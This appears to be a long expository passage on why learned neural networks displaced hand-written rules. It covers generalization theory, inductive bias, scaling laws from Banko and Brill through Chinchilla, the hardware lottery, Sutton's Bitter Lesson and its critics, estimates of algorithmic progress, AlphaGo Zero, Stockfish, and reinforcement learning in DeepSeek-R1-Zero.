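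Model size also had an unexpected effect. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that as models grow, error on new cases can fall, then rise as the model becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then fall again. Researchers call this double descent. It makes using larger networks seem less risky, but it also needs an explanation.

Learning can also be viewed as compression. A rule whose true error rate is above ε fits n examples perfectly with probability at most e^(−εn). There are only 2^k files of k bits. So if a trained network fits all n of its examples, and a scheme fixed in advance can compress it into k bits, its true error rate is very probably below about 0.69 × k / n. Reproducing 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, which gives a limit of 2.3, useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. A network that learned the true labels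 and fitted into 10,000 bits would have a limit of 0.14, about the error rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, but that would be extreme compression for 1.65 million weights. Simon and colleagues find this view insightful, but consider it an open question how training achieves the compression.

Simon and colleagues hope for a "mechanics" of learning that would predict average behaviour, as physics does for gases, instead of bounding the worst case. If the layers of a network become infinitely wide, its training can reduce to equations that mathematicians can solve. In the simplest such limit, the network does not learn new features, so the equations tend to overestimate how much data real networks need. In another limit, the network does learn features, and work on that case gave engineers a rule for adjusting the size of training steps as networks get wider. They can now tune a small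 model, using less computation, and reuse the settings on a large one. This useful theory arrived about a decade after AlexNet, and Simon and colleagues concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to a step that many of these accounts share. Researchers find that training tends to produce solutions with some property, such as small weights or smoothness, call the property "simplicity", and conclude that the solutions will work on new cases. But the classical theorems justify limiting the capacity of a whole set of rules, not favoring a single rule because it looks simple. How simple a rule looks depends on the language used to describe it. The family of curves sin(αx), for instance, has only one adjustable number, yet its capacity is infinite. The objection seems right. Even the bound for linear models helps only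 when real labels allow small weights, which is a fact about the world that has to be assumed.

### Convolution as built-in knowledge

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the convolutional network scored 33 points higher on new pictures than the fully connected one, though both fitted every training label and had similar numbers of weights. Some of the difference came from batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers, but the convolutional network still scored 82% without it. Most of the remaining difference probably came from the convolutional network's design.

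For one colour, a convolutional filter with a small grid of weights A computes this at each position (a, b) in the picture x:

z(a, b) = σ(sum over i and j of A(i, j) × x(a + i, b + j) + bias)

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours has 27 weights and can produce 1,024 outputs, one for each position. A fully connected layer, which joins every input to every output, needs about 3.1 million weights to produce the same number of outputs.

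The saving comes from people's knowledge that neighbouring pixels in a picture are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. This kind of inductive bias puts human knowledge back into a learned system. Hardt and Recht argue that most of the gains in deep learning come from structured layers like these. But the knowledge is far more general than a rule in an expert system. XCON's builders needed new rules for new products, whereas the same convolutional design works for dogs, strawberries and handwritten digits. The design also influences what the network learns without strictly limiting it, since the convolutional network could still memorise random labels.

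Designers may not need to supply even this much. Simon and colleagues report that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, perform about as well on images as convolutional networks given the same data, compute and training recipe. Transformers have less built-in knowledge of images, so they may learn from examples some of what is built into convolutional networks. Simon and colleagues take the result as a sign that the two designs have similar inductive biases.

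### Is deep learning alchemy?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper on kernel machines, the family that includes support vector machines. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that researchers were collecting tricks that worked without understanding why. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong, because engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), LeCun also objected to using only methods that people already understand.

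The history of support vector machines partly supports LeCun's argument, since researchers who insisted on guarantees had a reason to pass over the method that later succeeded. But Rahimi was mainly asking for better experiments. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes later proposals by Rahimi and several colleagues, including ablations like those Krizhevsky's team had run on AlexNet. Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for the more important systems people were starting to build. He and LeCun disagreed about how much the lack of theory mattered, but neither thought theory had guided the field's progress.

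Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, explains how the field could advance this way. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates conceptual rigour (clear ideas), epistemic rigour (scientific understanding) and operational rigour (reliable performance, established by testing). Aeronautical engineers test designs that theory already constrains, whereas in deep learning testing substitutes for understanding. Deep learning developers can also train systems directly to do better on the measures used in testing. Medicine also relies on treatments that nobody fully understands, but doctors cannot try thousands of variations on patients.

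Nguyen seems too generous in crediting symbolic AI with strong epistemic rigour on the grounds that people could trace what its programs did. DEC's staff could read every rule in XCON but still struggled to predict how a new rule would affect the others.

The account of testing is more convincing, and it also shows what researchers gave up. The guarantee behind a hidden test covers only new cases from the same source. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach. If nearly all the cows in a test set are in fields, a classifier can score well by relying on the grass, and a larger test set of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

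## How much data and computing power contributed

Theory could not predict how well a large network would do, so researchers measured it. They trained the same methods on increasing amounts of data, and later with increasing compute, and recorded how the errors fell. These experiments show how much adding either resource reduces error. It is harder to work out how much each contributed to the field's actual progress, because data, compute and methods all improved over the same years.

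### A billion words

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill describe how they chose to spend a fixed amount of time improving a grammar checker. They could have designed better features or a new learning method, but decided first to give existing methods much more text. The program had to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody had to label examples by hand, because well-edited text already contains the right word and the researchers only had to hide it. They collected a billion words of news, literature, scientific abstracts and government transcripts, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and tested the methods on a million words from the Wall Street Journal.

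Accuracy was still rising at a billion words of training text. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill report that the worst of five learning methods did better with about 20 million words than the best did with one million. A very simple method, which only counted the words just before and after the gap, was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion. Most researchers were comparing methods on a million words or less, so some of their conclusions may have held only at that size.

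The researchers also had the program label extra text itself. Ten versions of a classifier voted on each gap, and the program kept the cases where all ten agreed.

| Training text | Errors on "then" or "than" | Errors on "among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct labels | 3.8% | 18.2% |
| The same, plus 100 million words labelled by the program | 2.9% | 17.3% |
| The same, plus 500 million words labelled by the program | 4.1% | 17.5% |
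| 1 billion words, correct labels | 1.2% | 9.8% |

Training on the program's own labels helped a little and then stopped helping. The program needed many examples of people choosing the right word. Training on the same kind of text with the writers' own choices cut errors by about two thirds for the first pair of words and almost half for the second.

More text could not fix every mistake. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the mistakes that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a useful clue that had never appeared in training, so more text might have helped. Another 42% needed better features, because the nearby words did not show which word was correct. In "It's like you're king of the hill", for example, "your" would fit just as well until the reader gets further.

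Free labels were also rare. People checking a program's output would have needed about 1.5 million hours, or $15 million at $10 an hour, to mark the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection. Pretraining later avoided this cost by applying Banko and Brill's method, which used words already in the text as labels, to every word.

### 300 million photographs

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that for five years after AlexNet, vision networks and graphics chips kept growing while the largest standard training set stayed at about a million pictures. They wanted to know whether the advice in the 2009 article by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, which their title refers to, still held.

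Google had a collection of 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had labeled the images using the surrounding web pages and users' clicks, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses, for instance, were labeled "tortoise". Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on the collection for about two months, using 50 graphics chips, and then trained it further on ImageNet. For comparison, they trained the same network on ImageNet alone.

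AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%. A later network trained on almost the same pictures had an error of 6.1%. The test conditions differed somewhat, but deeper networks, faster chips and better training had evidently removed more than half of the errors without new labelled data. Training on 250 times as many pictures then reduced the error from 6.1% to 5.3%, or by about an eighth. ImageNet's large labelled collection made the 2012 result possible, but additional data explains little of the next five years' progress on that benchmark.

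This may understate the value of data, because Sun and colleagues ran out of time after four of the ten passes they had planned. The extra data helped the larger network more, adding 3 points for a 152-layer network and 1.87 for a 50-layer one on a test of finding objects in pictures. An earlier study with 100 million Flickr photographs had found that the benefit levelled off, and Sun and colleagues suspect that its networks were too small. So a researcher with plenty of pictures but little computing power would have had less evidence that more data helps.

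The quality of an image collection matters as well as its size. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a later Google collection of nearly 3 billion images. A model trained on it did better than one trained on the earlier 300 million, even when each had processed fewer than 300 million images. Both models had seen the same number of different images by then, so the newer collection's advantage must have come from the choice of images or the quality of the labels.

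### What a power law costs

Sun and colleagues concluded that performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. Others describe the same kind of curve with a power law, in which m is the number of training examples:

error = a × m^(−b)

The number a depends on the task and the method, and b measures how steeply the error falls as the amount of data, m, grows. Halving the error requires 2^(1/b) times as much data. If b is 0.1, that factor is 2^10, or 1,024. If b is 0.3, it is 2^3.33, or about ten. A small difference in b can therefore determine whether a project is affordable.

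In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured b for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took subsets of each training set, starting at roughly a thousandth of the whole and doubling in size each time. For each size, they searched for the network that did best on a separate set of examples. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics-chip time, spread over many machines.

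| Exponent | Where it comes from | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Typical prediction of earlier theory | 4 times |
| −0.35 | Steepest curve that Hestness and colleagues found | 7 times |
| −0.128 | Translation from German to English | 225 times |
| −0.07 | Shallowest curve that they found | 20,000 times |

Banko and Brill's figures, recalculated this way, give exponents of about −0.16 for "then" and "than" and about −0.09 for "among" and "between". These exponents fall in the same range, although Banko and Brill used much simpler methods than deep networks.

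Such a curve is straight only in its middle range. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing, and with a great deal, its error approaches a floor that no method can get below, because some inputs are ambiguous. Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the middle of the curve without changing its slope. At the slope for translation, a design that cuts the error by a fifth has the same effect as training on 5.7 times as much data.

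Whether or not theories existed, these results gave managers a reason to prefer data and compute. Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu wrote that advances in network design depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company can buy more data or chips and predict roughly what it will get. Predicting the combined effect of both took more work. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) noted that earlier studies had found power laws relating error to the amount of data without giving a way to forecast a particular model's error, and set out to provide one.

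### Scaling laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, extended the measurements to language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained networks ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They measured the loss, which for a single token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.61 when p is 0.2 and falls to 0 when p is 1.

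When neither data nor model size limited training, the loss fell as compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. For a given number of weights, the network's shape, such as its number of layers, made little difference within a wide range. The researchers recommended using ten times as much compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

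Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model and text should grow at the same rate, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. One of their formulas for the loss of a model with N weights and D tokens of training text was:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

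The 1.69 is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. DeepMind then used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, and it answered 67.5% of the questions in a broad set of exams correctly, against 60% for Gopher.

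Other researchers have corrected both studies. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published chart and found that the formula above fitted it poorly. Their own fit has a floor of 1.82 and different exponents, but it supports the main advice to use about 20 tokens per weight. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement between the two laws to how the OpenAI group counted weights and to the small size of its models.

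Companies then began training small models on more data than the advice recommended. Following the advice minimises the cost of training, but a company also pays every time somebody uses the model, and small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest version of its 2024 model Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

A lower loss no longer reliably means a more capable model. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) reported the pretraining losses of models from Anthropic, the company he, McCandlish and others had founded after leaving OpenAI. These losses measure only how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored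 130, 133 and 140 on the company's combined index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. The scaling laws describe pretraining, but much of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning.

### The hardware lottery

Spending more on compute helps only if a method can use the chips on the market. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win out over a better one because it suits the available hardware and software.

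Graphics chips happened to suit neural networks. To draw a scene in a video game, a chip applies the same arithmetic to a huge number of points, so its designers gave it many small processors that work at once. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another, so a graphics chip can do many of them at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. A program like XCON, by contrast, applied one rule, updated its record of the order, and only then worked out which rule came next, so thousands of processors would mostly have been idle.

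Graphics chips greatly reduced the cost of training large neural networks. In 2012 a Google team trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines for three days. The next year a Stanford-led team trained one of similar size in a couple of days on three machines fitted with graphics chips. AlexNet needed only two graphics cards. Sales to video game players had in effect funded the development of this hardware, which neural-network researchers could never have afforded to commission.

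Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, call Hooker's account "obviously an incomplete explanation". The breakthrough in vision also relied on many new training methods, and researchers had put off trying large networks because they believed that deep ones were too hard to train and would inevitably fit their examples too closely. The timing supports this criticism. Nvidia released tools for general-purpose calculation on its graphics chips in 2007, yet systems with hand-designed features still won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011.

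Symbolic AI also shows that suitable hardware is not enough, since the market for expert systems collapsed even though they had Lisp machines. So the hardware lottery seems to explain why neural networks became practical around 2010 rather than ten years later, but not why they then did so well.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a broader claim about computing in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that the price of computation falls steadily and exponentially, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Yet researchers, he says, plan as if the amount were fixed. With a fixed amount, the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know about the task.

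Sutton argues that building knowledge into a system always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but that progress later levels off. Time spent adding knowledge is time not spent on using computation, and the added knowledge complicates the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He thinks two kinds of method can use almost any amount of computation: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning. Breakthroughs therefore eventually come from people who scale up search and learning, as he says happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He advises researchers to build in only general methods for discovering things, rather than what people have already discovered.

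The hand-written pronunciation rules of the 1980s support his point about complication. But they immediately made BBN's program worse, which counts against the claim that knowledge always helps at first.

His explanation of where the computation comes from needs correcting. Leech and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train AI systems grew by a factor of 10 billion between 2010 and 2020. Even if the price of computation had halved every year, it would have fallen only about a thousandfold. Most of the rest must have come from people running more chips for longer. Falling prices made the early results possible, but later growth depended on organisations deciding that the results were worth paying for.

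Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer who calls himself a non-expert on the subject, objects that "ultimately" is too vague to guide anyone. It could mean five years or a hundred, and in the meantime a mixture of knowledge and computation may be best. The chess program Deep Blue, one of Sutton's examples, used massive search but also judged positions by about 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. Timing also mattered for Jelinek's speech recogniser, whose method was right in the long run but far too slow for everyday use in 1984.

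Nielsen also questions the choice of examples. Nobody trains a network to serve as a pocket calculator or an operating system, and better mathematics has contributed far more than faster machines to factoring large numbers. Nielsen argues that excluding such cases as non-AI problems defines AI as whatever people have trouble programming, which makes Sutton's rule true almost by definition. This seems the more damaging of his two objections. Sutton picked four fields in which learning or search had already won, so his essay shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

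### Where the human design went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had moved to other parts of AI work rather than disappeared. People designed convolutional networks around the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. For most new problems, they also design a network and a training routine, assemble the training sets, and choose the labels. Chip designers study the networks to find shortcuts that save power. Brooks calls it sleight of hand to count only the knowledge that researchers no longer write into the systems.

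Brooks gives the example of a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which a network trained for driving classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Cameras record the same red very differently in different light, and the network had not learned to allow for this from tens of millions of pictures. Engineers could train it on more pictures chosen to teach this, or build in a step that corrects the colours. Brooks thinks a person supplies the knowledge either way.

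Learned systems still need human work, but the amount matters too. Leech and colleagues cite Arora and Zhang's calculation of how much new design went into a network that is 95% accurate on ImageNet. Starting from the standard practice of 2011, a complete description of the network and its training takes 1,032 bits, about as much as 129 letters of text. A single one of XCON's 6,200 rules took more space. The comparison leaves out the image labels, and a design with a short description can still take years to find. But nobody has to rewrite that description whenever a new dog breed or product appears.

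Later work has also weakened his example of convolution, because transformers do about as well on images without convolution's built-in assumption. His point about labels applies to ImageNet, where people checked the pictures one by one, but less to Google's 300 million images or to raw text, which people produced for other reasons.

Brooks also argued that the method was too expensive to last. Chips were improving more slowly, a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing compared with 20 for a human brain, and only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs. Costs kept rising, but companies paid them, and the systems kept improving. His proposal to judge a method by all the money, energy and human effort it requires remains sensible, and by that measure a hand-written program may still be better for a small, stable task.

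### Dividing the credit

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared performance with computing power over several decades in weather forecasting, protein folding, oil exploration and two board games. Computing power statistically explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field, and equal steps of improvement required exponentially more of it. These percentages are hard to interpret because methods also improved over the same decades, and a calculation that leaves out better methods will attribute some of their effect to computing power.

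For learned systems, researchers usually measure how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, but attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to growing compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, December 2025) placed models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale and estimated an efficiency gain of about six times a year.

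The two rates can lead to different conclusions about whether compute or better methods contribute more. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and a model's ability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency. Measured in doublings, better methods then contribute 43% of the combined growth if efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, and 56% if it grows by a factor of six.

The multiplication is doubtful because some methods help more in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. Removing inventions from small models one at a time accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published work brought the total to less than a hundredfold. The paper found that most of the rest depended on scale.

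The largest such case was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, to transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the amounts of compute in use by 2017, the ratio was about 77. This qualifies the earlier finding by Hestness and colleagues that better designs do not change the slope, though their curves were plotted against data and these against compute. Other improvements, such as a better procedure for adjusting the weights, gave the same benefit at every size.

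When a method's value grows with compute, there is no single correct way to split the credit for progress between the two. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025, then uses new methods to train a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had run the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the old ones might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The rest of the apparent gain exists only because compute and methods grew together, so it could be credited to either.

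There is some evidence that methods have recently contributed more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of abilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration came around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering.

Jared Kaplan wrote in a December 2026 article that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows for the possibility that the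 largest models used more.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, adds that Anthropic had been asking lawmakers since June to lower the legal threshold for regulating large models from 10^26 operations to 10^25, so it had a reason to stress how much a smaller training run can do. The report also says that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The final training run has become a poor measure of how much computing went into a model, since much of the other computing went into finding the methods that made the run efficient.

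### Whether better methods refute Sutton

Methods mattered as well as the amount of computing power, contrary to a crude reading of *The Bitter Lesson*. Kaplan's figures show this, and so does Chinchilla, which outperformed a model four times its size with about the same compute.

Sutton recommended general methods that improve as computation grows over methods that contain people's knowledge of the task. The transformer has no grammar or facts about the world built in, and its advantage over the LSTM increases with compute. It is the largest identified gain in algorithmic efficiency, and it fits his recommendation even though it is usually counted under "algorithms" rather than "compute".

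Sutton's argument would be weaker if the recent gains came from people writing down how to do particular tasks. Reinforcement learning comes closer to this than pretraining does, because people have to decide what the model should practise and what counts as success. Anthropic runs thousands of environments for this practice, according to 机器之心. A programmer who writes tests for a piece of software uses knowledge of software, but the tests don't contain instructions for writing it. This is the kind of relocated human work that Brooks described, and it only partly fits Sutton's advice. Laboratories do not publish how much of their progress depends on it.

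All of these estimates also compare one learned system with another, so none directly measures how much compute contributed to the shift from hand-written rules to learning. That contribution is easier to infer from what limited each method. XCON would have produced the same configurations, with the same mistakes, on a machine a million times faster. Its builders were limited by specialists' time, which did not get cheaper. Networks made fewer mistakes when given more compute and data, so each fall in the price of computing gave people another reason to switch to them.

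## Systems trained with and without human examples

Most of the data that made networks more accurate came from people, who wrote the text, took the photographs or supplied the labels. But a network can also learn without copying anyone, as DeepMind's Atari program did by using the game score. To find out how much human examples matter, researchers can train similar systems with and without them. Board games suit this experiment because a program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won.

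### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

IBM's chess program Deep Blue relied on search and a hand-tuned evaluation. The search tried out moves, the replies to them, the replies to those replies and so on, at about 200 million positions a second. Chess games are too long to search to the end, so the program had to judge unfinished games. It added up features of the position, such as the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight:

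evaluation = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

A learned spam filter uses the same kind of sum, but Deep Blue's engineers chose the features and set most of the weights themselves, with advice from grandmasters. DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that the best chess programs were so closely tuned to chess that adapting them to other problems took a lot of human effort.

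Go was harder to program this way. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had written a good evaluation function. Strong players judge a position partly by its shape and cannot fully explain how. DeepMind's AlphaGo used two neural networks instead. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, so that the search could concentrate on the likely ones. It first learned to predict the moves people had made in about 30 million positions, which is imitation learning, and then improved by reinforcement learning. The value network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

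### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a successor that used no human games at all. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, which started with random weights and improved by repeating this loop:

1. The network takes the board as input and gives a probability for each move, along with a prediction of who will win.
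2. A search runs 1,600 simulations from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has tried only a few times.
3. The program picks its move according to how often the search tried each one, and continues until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predictions closer to the actual result.
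5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far, it plays the next 25,000 games.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the training step reduces this quantity for each position:

(z − v)² − sum over all moves of π × ln(p)

Here v is the predicted result, and z is the actual one, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the share of simulations that the search used on it. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and uses 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then moves the network's probability towards 50%, and the next search starts from a better estimate.

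The loop depends on the network playing better with search than without it. DeepMind measured this in Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The largest AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055 when it chose its most probable move without searching and 5,185 when it used search.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind (2017) described the program as "its own teacher". But the score overstates the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, changing the type of layers added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about another 600.

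They isolated the effect of human examples better by training the same network design on records of games between amateurs.

| | Trained on human games | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Professional players' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Stronger at first | Stronger within 24 hours of training |

According to the paper's text, the human-trained network predicted the winner better, but these figures, from its appendix, show the opposite. The human-trained network was better at predicting people's moves but worse at winning. Even so, AlphaGo Zero, which trained on no human games, chose the same move as a professional about half the time, so much of what professionals do must follow from the game itself.

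Both networks learned by copying moves. The self-taught network copied those chosen by its own search, which kept getting stronger, while the amateurs' games stayed the same. Records of stronger human play might have narrowed the gap. A system that started from human data could also reach superhuman play. AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some hand-designed features, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero then beat it by 89 games to 11.

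People still supplied some knowledge, which Silver and colleagues list as the rules, the scoring system, the board's grid shape and the fact that a position means the same when rotated or reflected. The program worked out the rest, including standard corner sequences that professionals play, some of which it later dropped for previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that beginners learn in their first lessons.

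A program can do without human examples if it has exact feedback that takes little compute to produce. Two people playing Go around the clock, at an hour a game, would need about 560 years to play 4.9 million games.

### Stockfish

The chess engine Stockfish is a rare test of whether people give up hand-written knowledge that works. Volunteers had refined its hand-written evaluation for over a decade, and the engine already played far better than any human. In 2017 AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish. Stockfish's developers added a small learned evaluation in 2020 and had removed the hand-written one by early 2024, though they kept the hand-written search.

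The new network was trained without human moves, at first on positions that Stockfish had scored by searching ahead with its old evaluation. It learned to estimate in one step what the written rules could find only by looking several moves ahead, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search. Some of the old chess knowledge therefore passed into the new evaluation through the scores. Later networks also learned from the games of Leela Chess Zero, an open project based on AlphaZero's method.

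The developers accept changes to the engine according to how many test games it wins, and the learned evaluation won more. They already had a written evaluation and people willing to maintain it, so neither a missing theory nor a shortage of experts can explain the change. This is good evidence that measured results alone can persuade people to replace written knowledge, at least in a field where measuring takes very little effort.

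### How a language model is trained

A language model usually goes through three kinds of training. The first, pretraining, teaches it to imitate a huge amount of human text by predicting the next token. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes along with their knowledge. It also might not answer questions, since an exam question on a web page is often followed by another question.

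Companies therefore collect demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good answers, and continue training on them. This is called supervised fine-tuning. The training rule is unchanged, except that only the answer's tokens count. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun points out that getting experts to write answers becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows, because there is always a long tail of questions nobody has covered.

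Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of human-written answers. The model produces several answers, and a person, another model or an ordinary program scores them. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for software, it can run tests on the code.

### Compounding error

There is another reason to go beyond imitation, which applies to any system that has to act many times in a row. Suppose a learner copies an expert and makes a mistake with probability e at each of T steps, as long as it stays in situations like those in the recordings. If it recovers from every mistake at once, it can expect e × T bad steps. But a mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, as when a self-driving car drifts towards the kerb, and there it has no examples to copy. In the worst case, every later step goes wrong too. A mistake at the first step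 then costs T steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is at most:

e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T × (T + 1) / 2

If the learner never recovers from an error, the expected number of bad steps in a long task can grow in proportion to e × T², where e is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the learner can expect 0.1 bad steps if it always recovers, but up to about 5 if it never does. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises these figures to 0.2 and about 20. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this kind in 2010.

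The bound describes the worst case, and a learner that can notice and correct its mistakes will do much better. Demonstrations rarely teach this, because people tend to write down the solution and leave out the false starts. Reinforcement learning gives the model practice in the situations that its own mistakes create.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether a language model could learn to reason without demonstrations. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, suspected that human solutions might hold a model back because they often omit reflection and checking. The team created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model.

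For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each a reward for being correct and another, with the same weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Training then used the advantage of each answer, which measures how much better it did than the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

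On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Without human-written examples of how to do so, it began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

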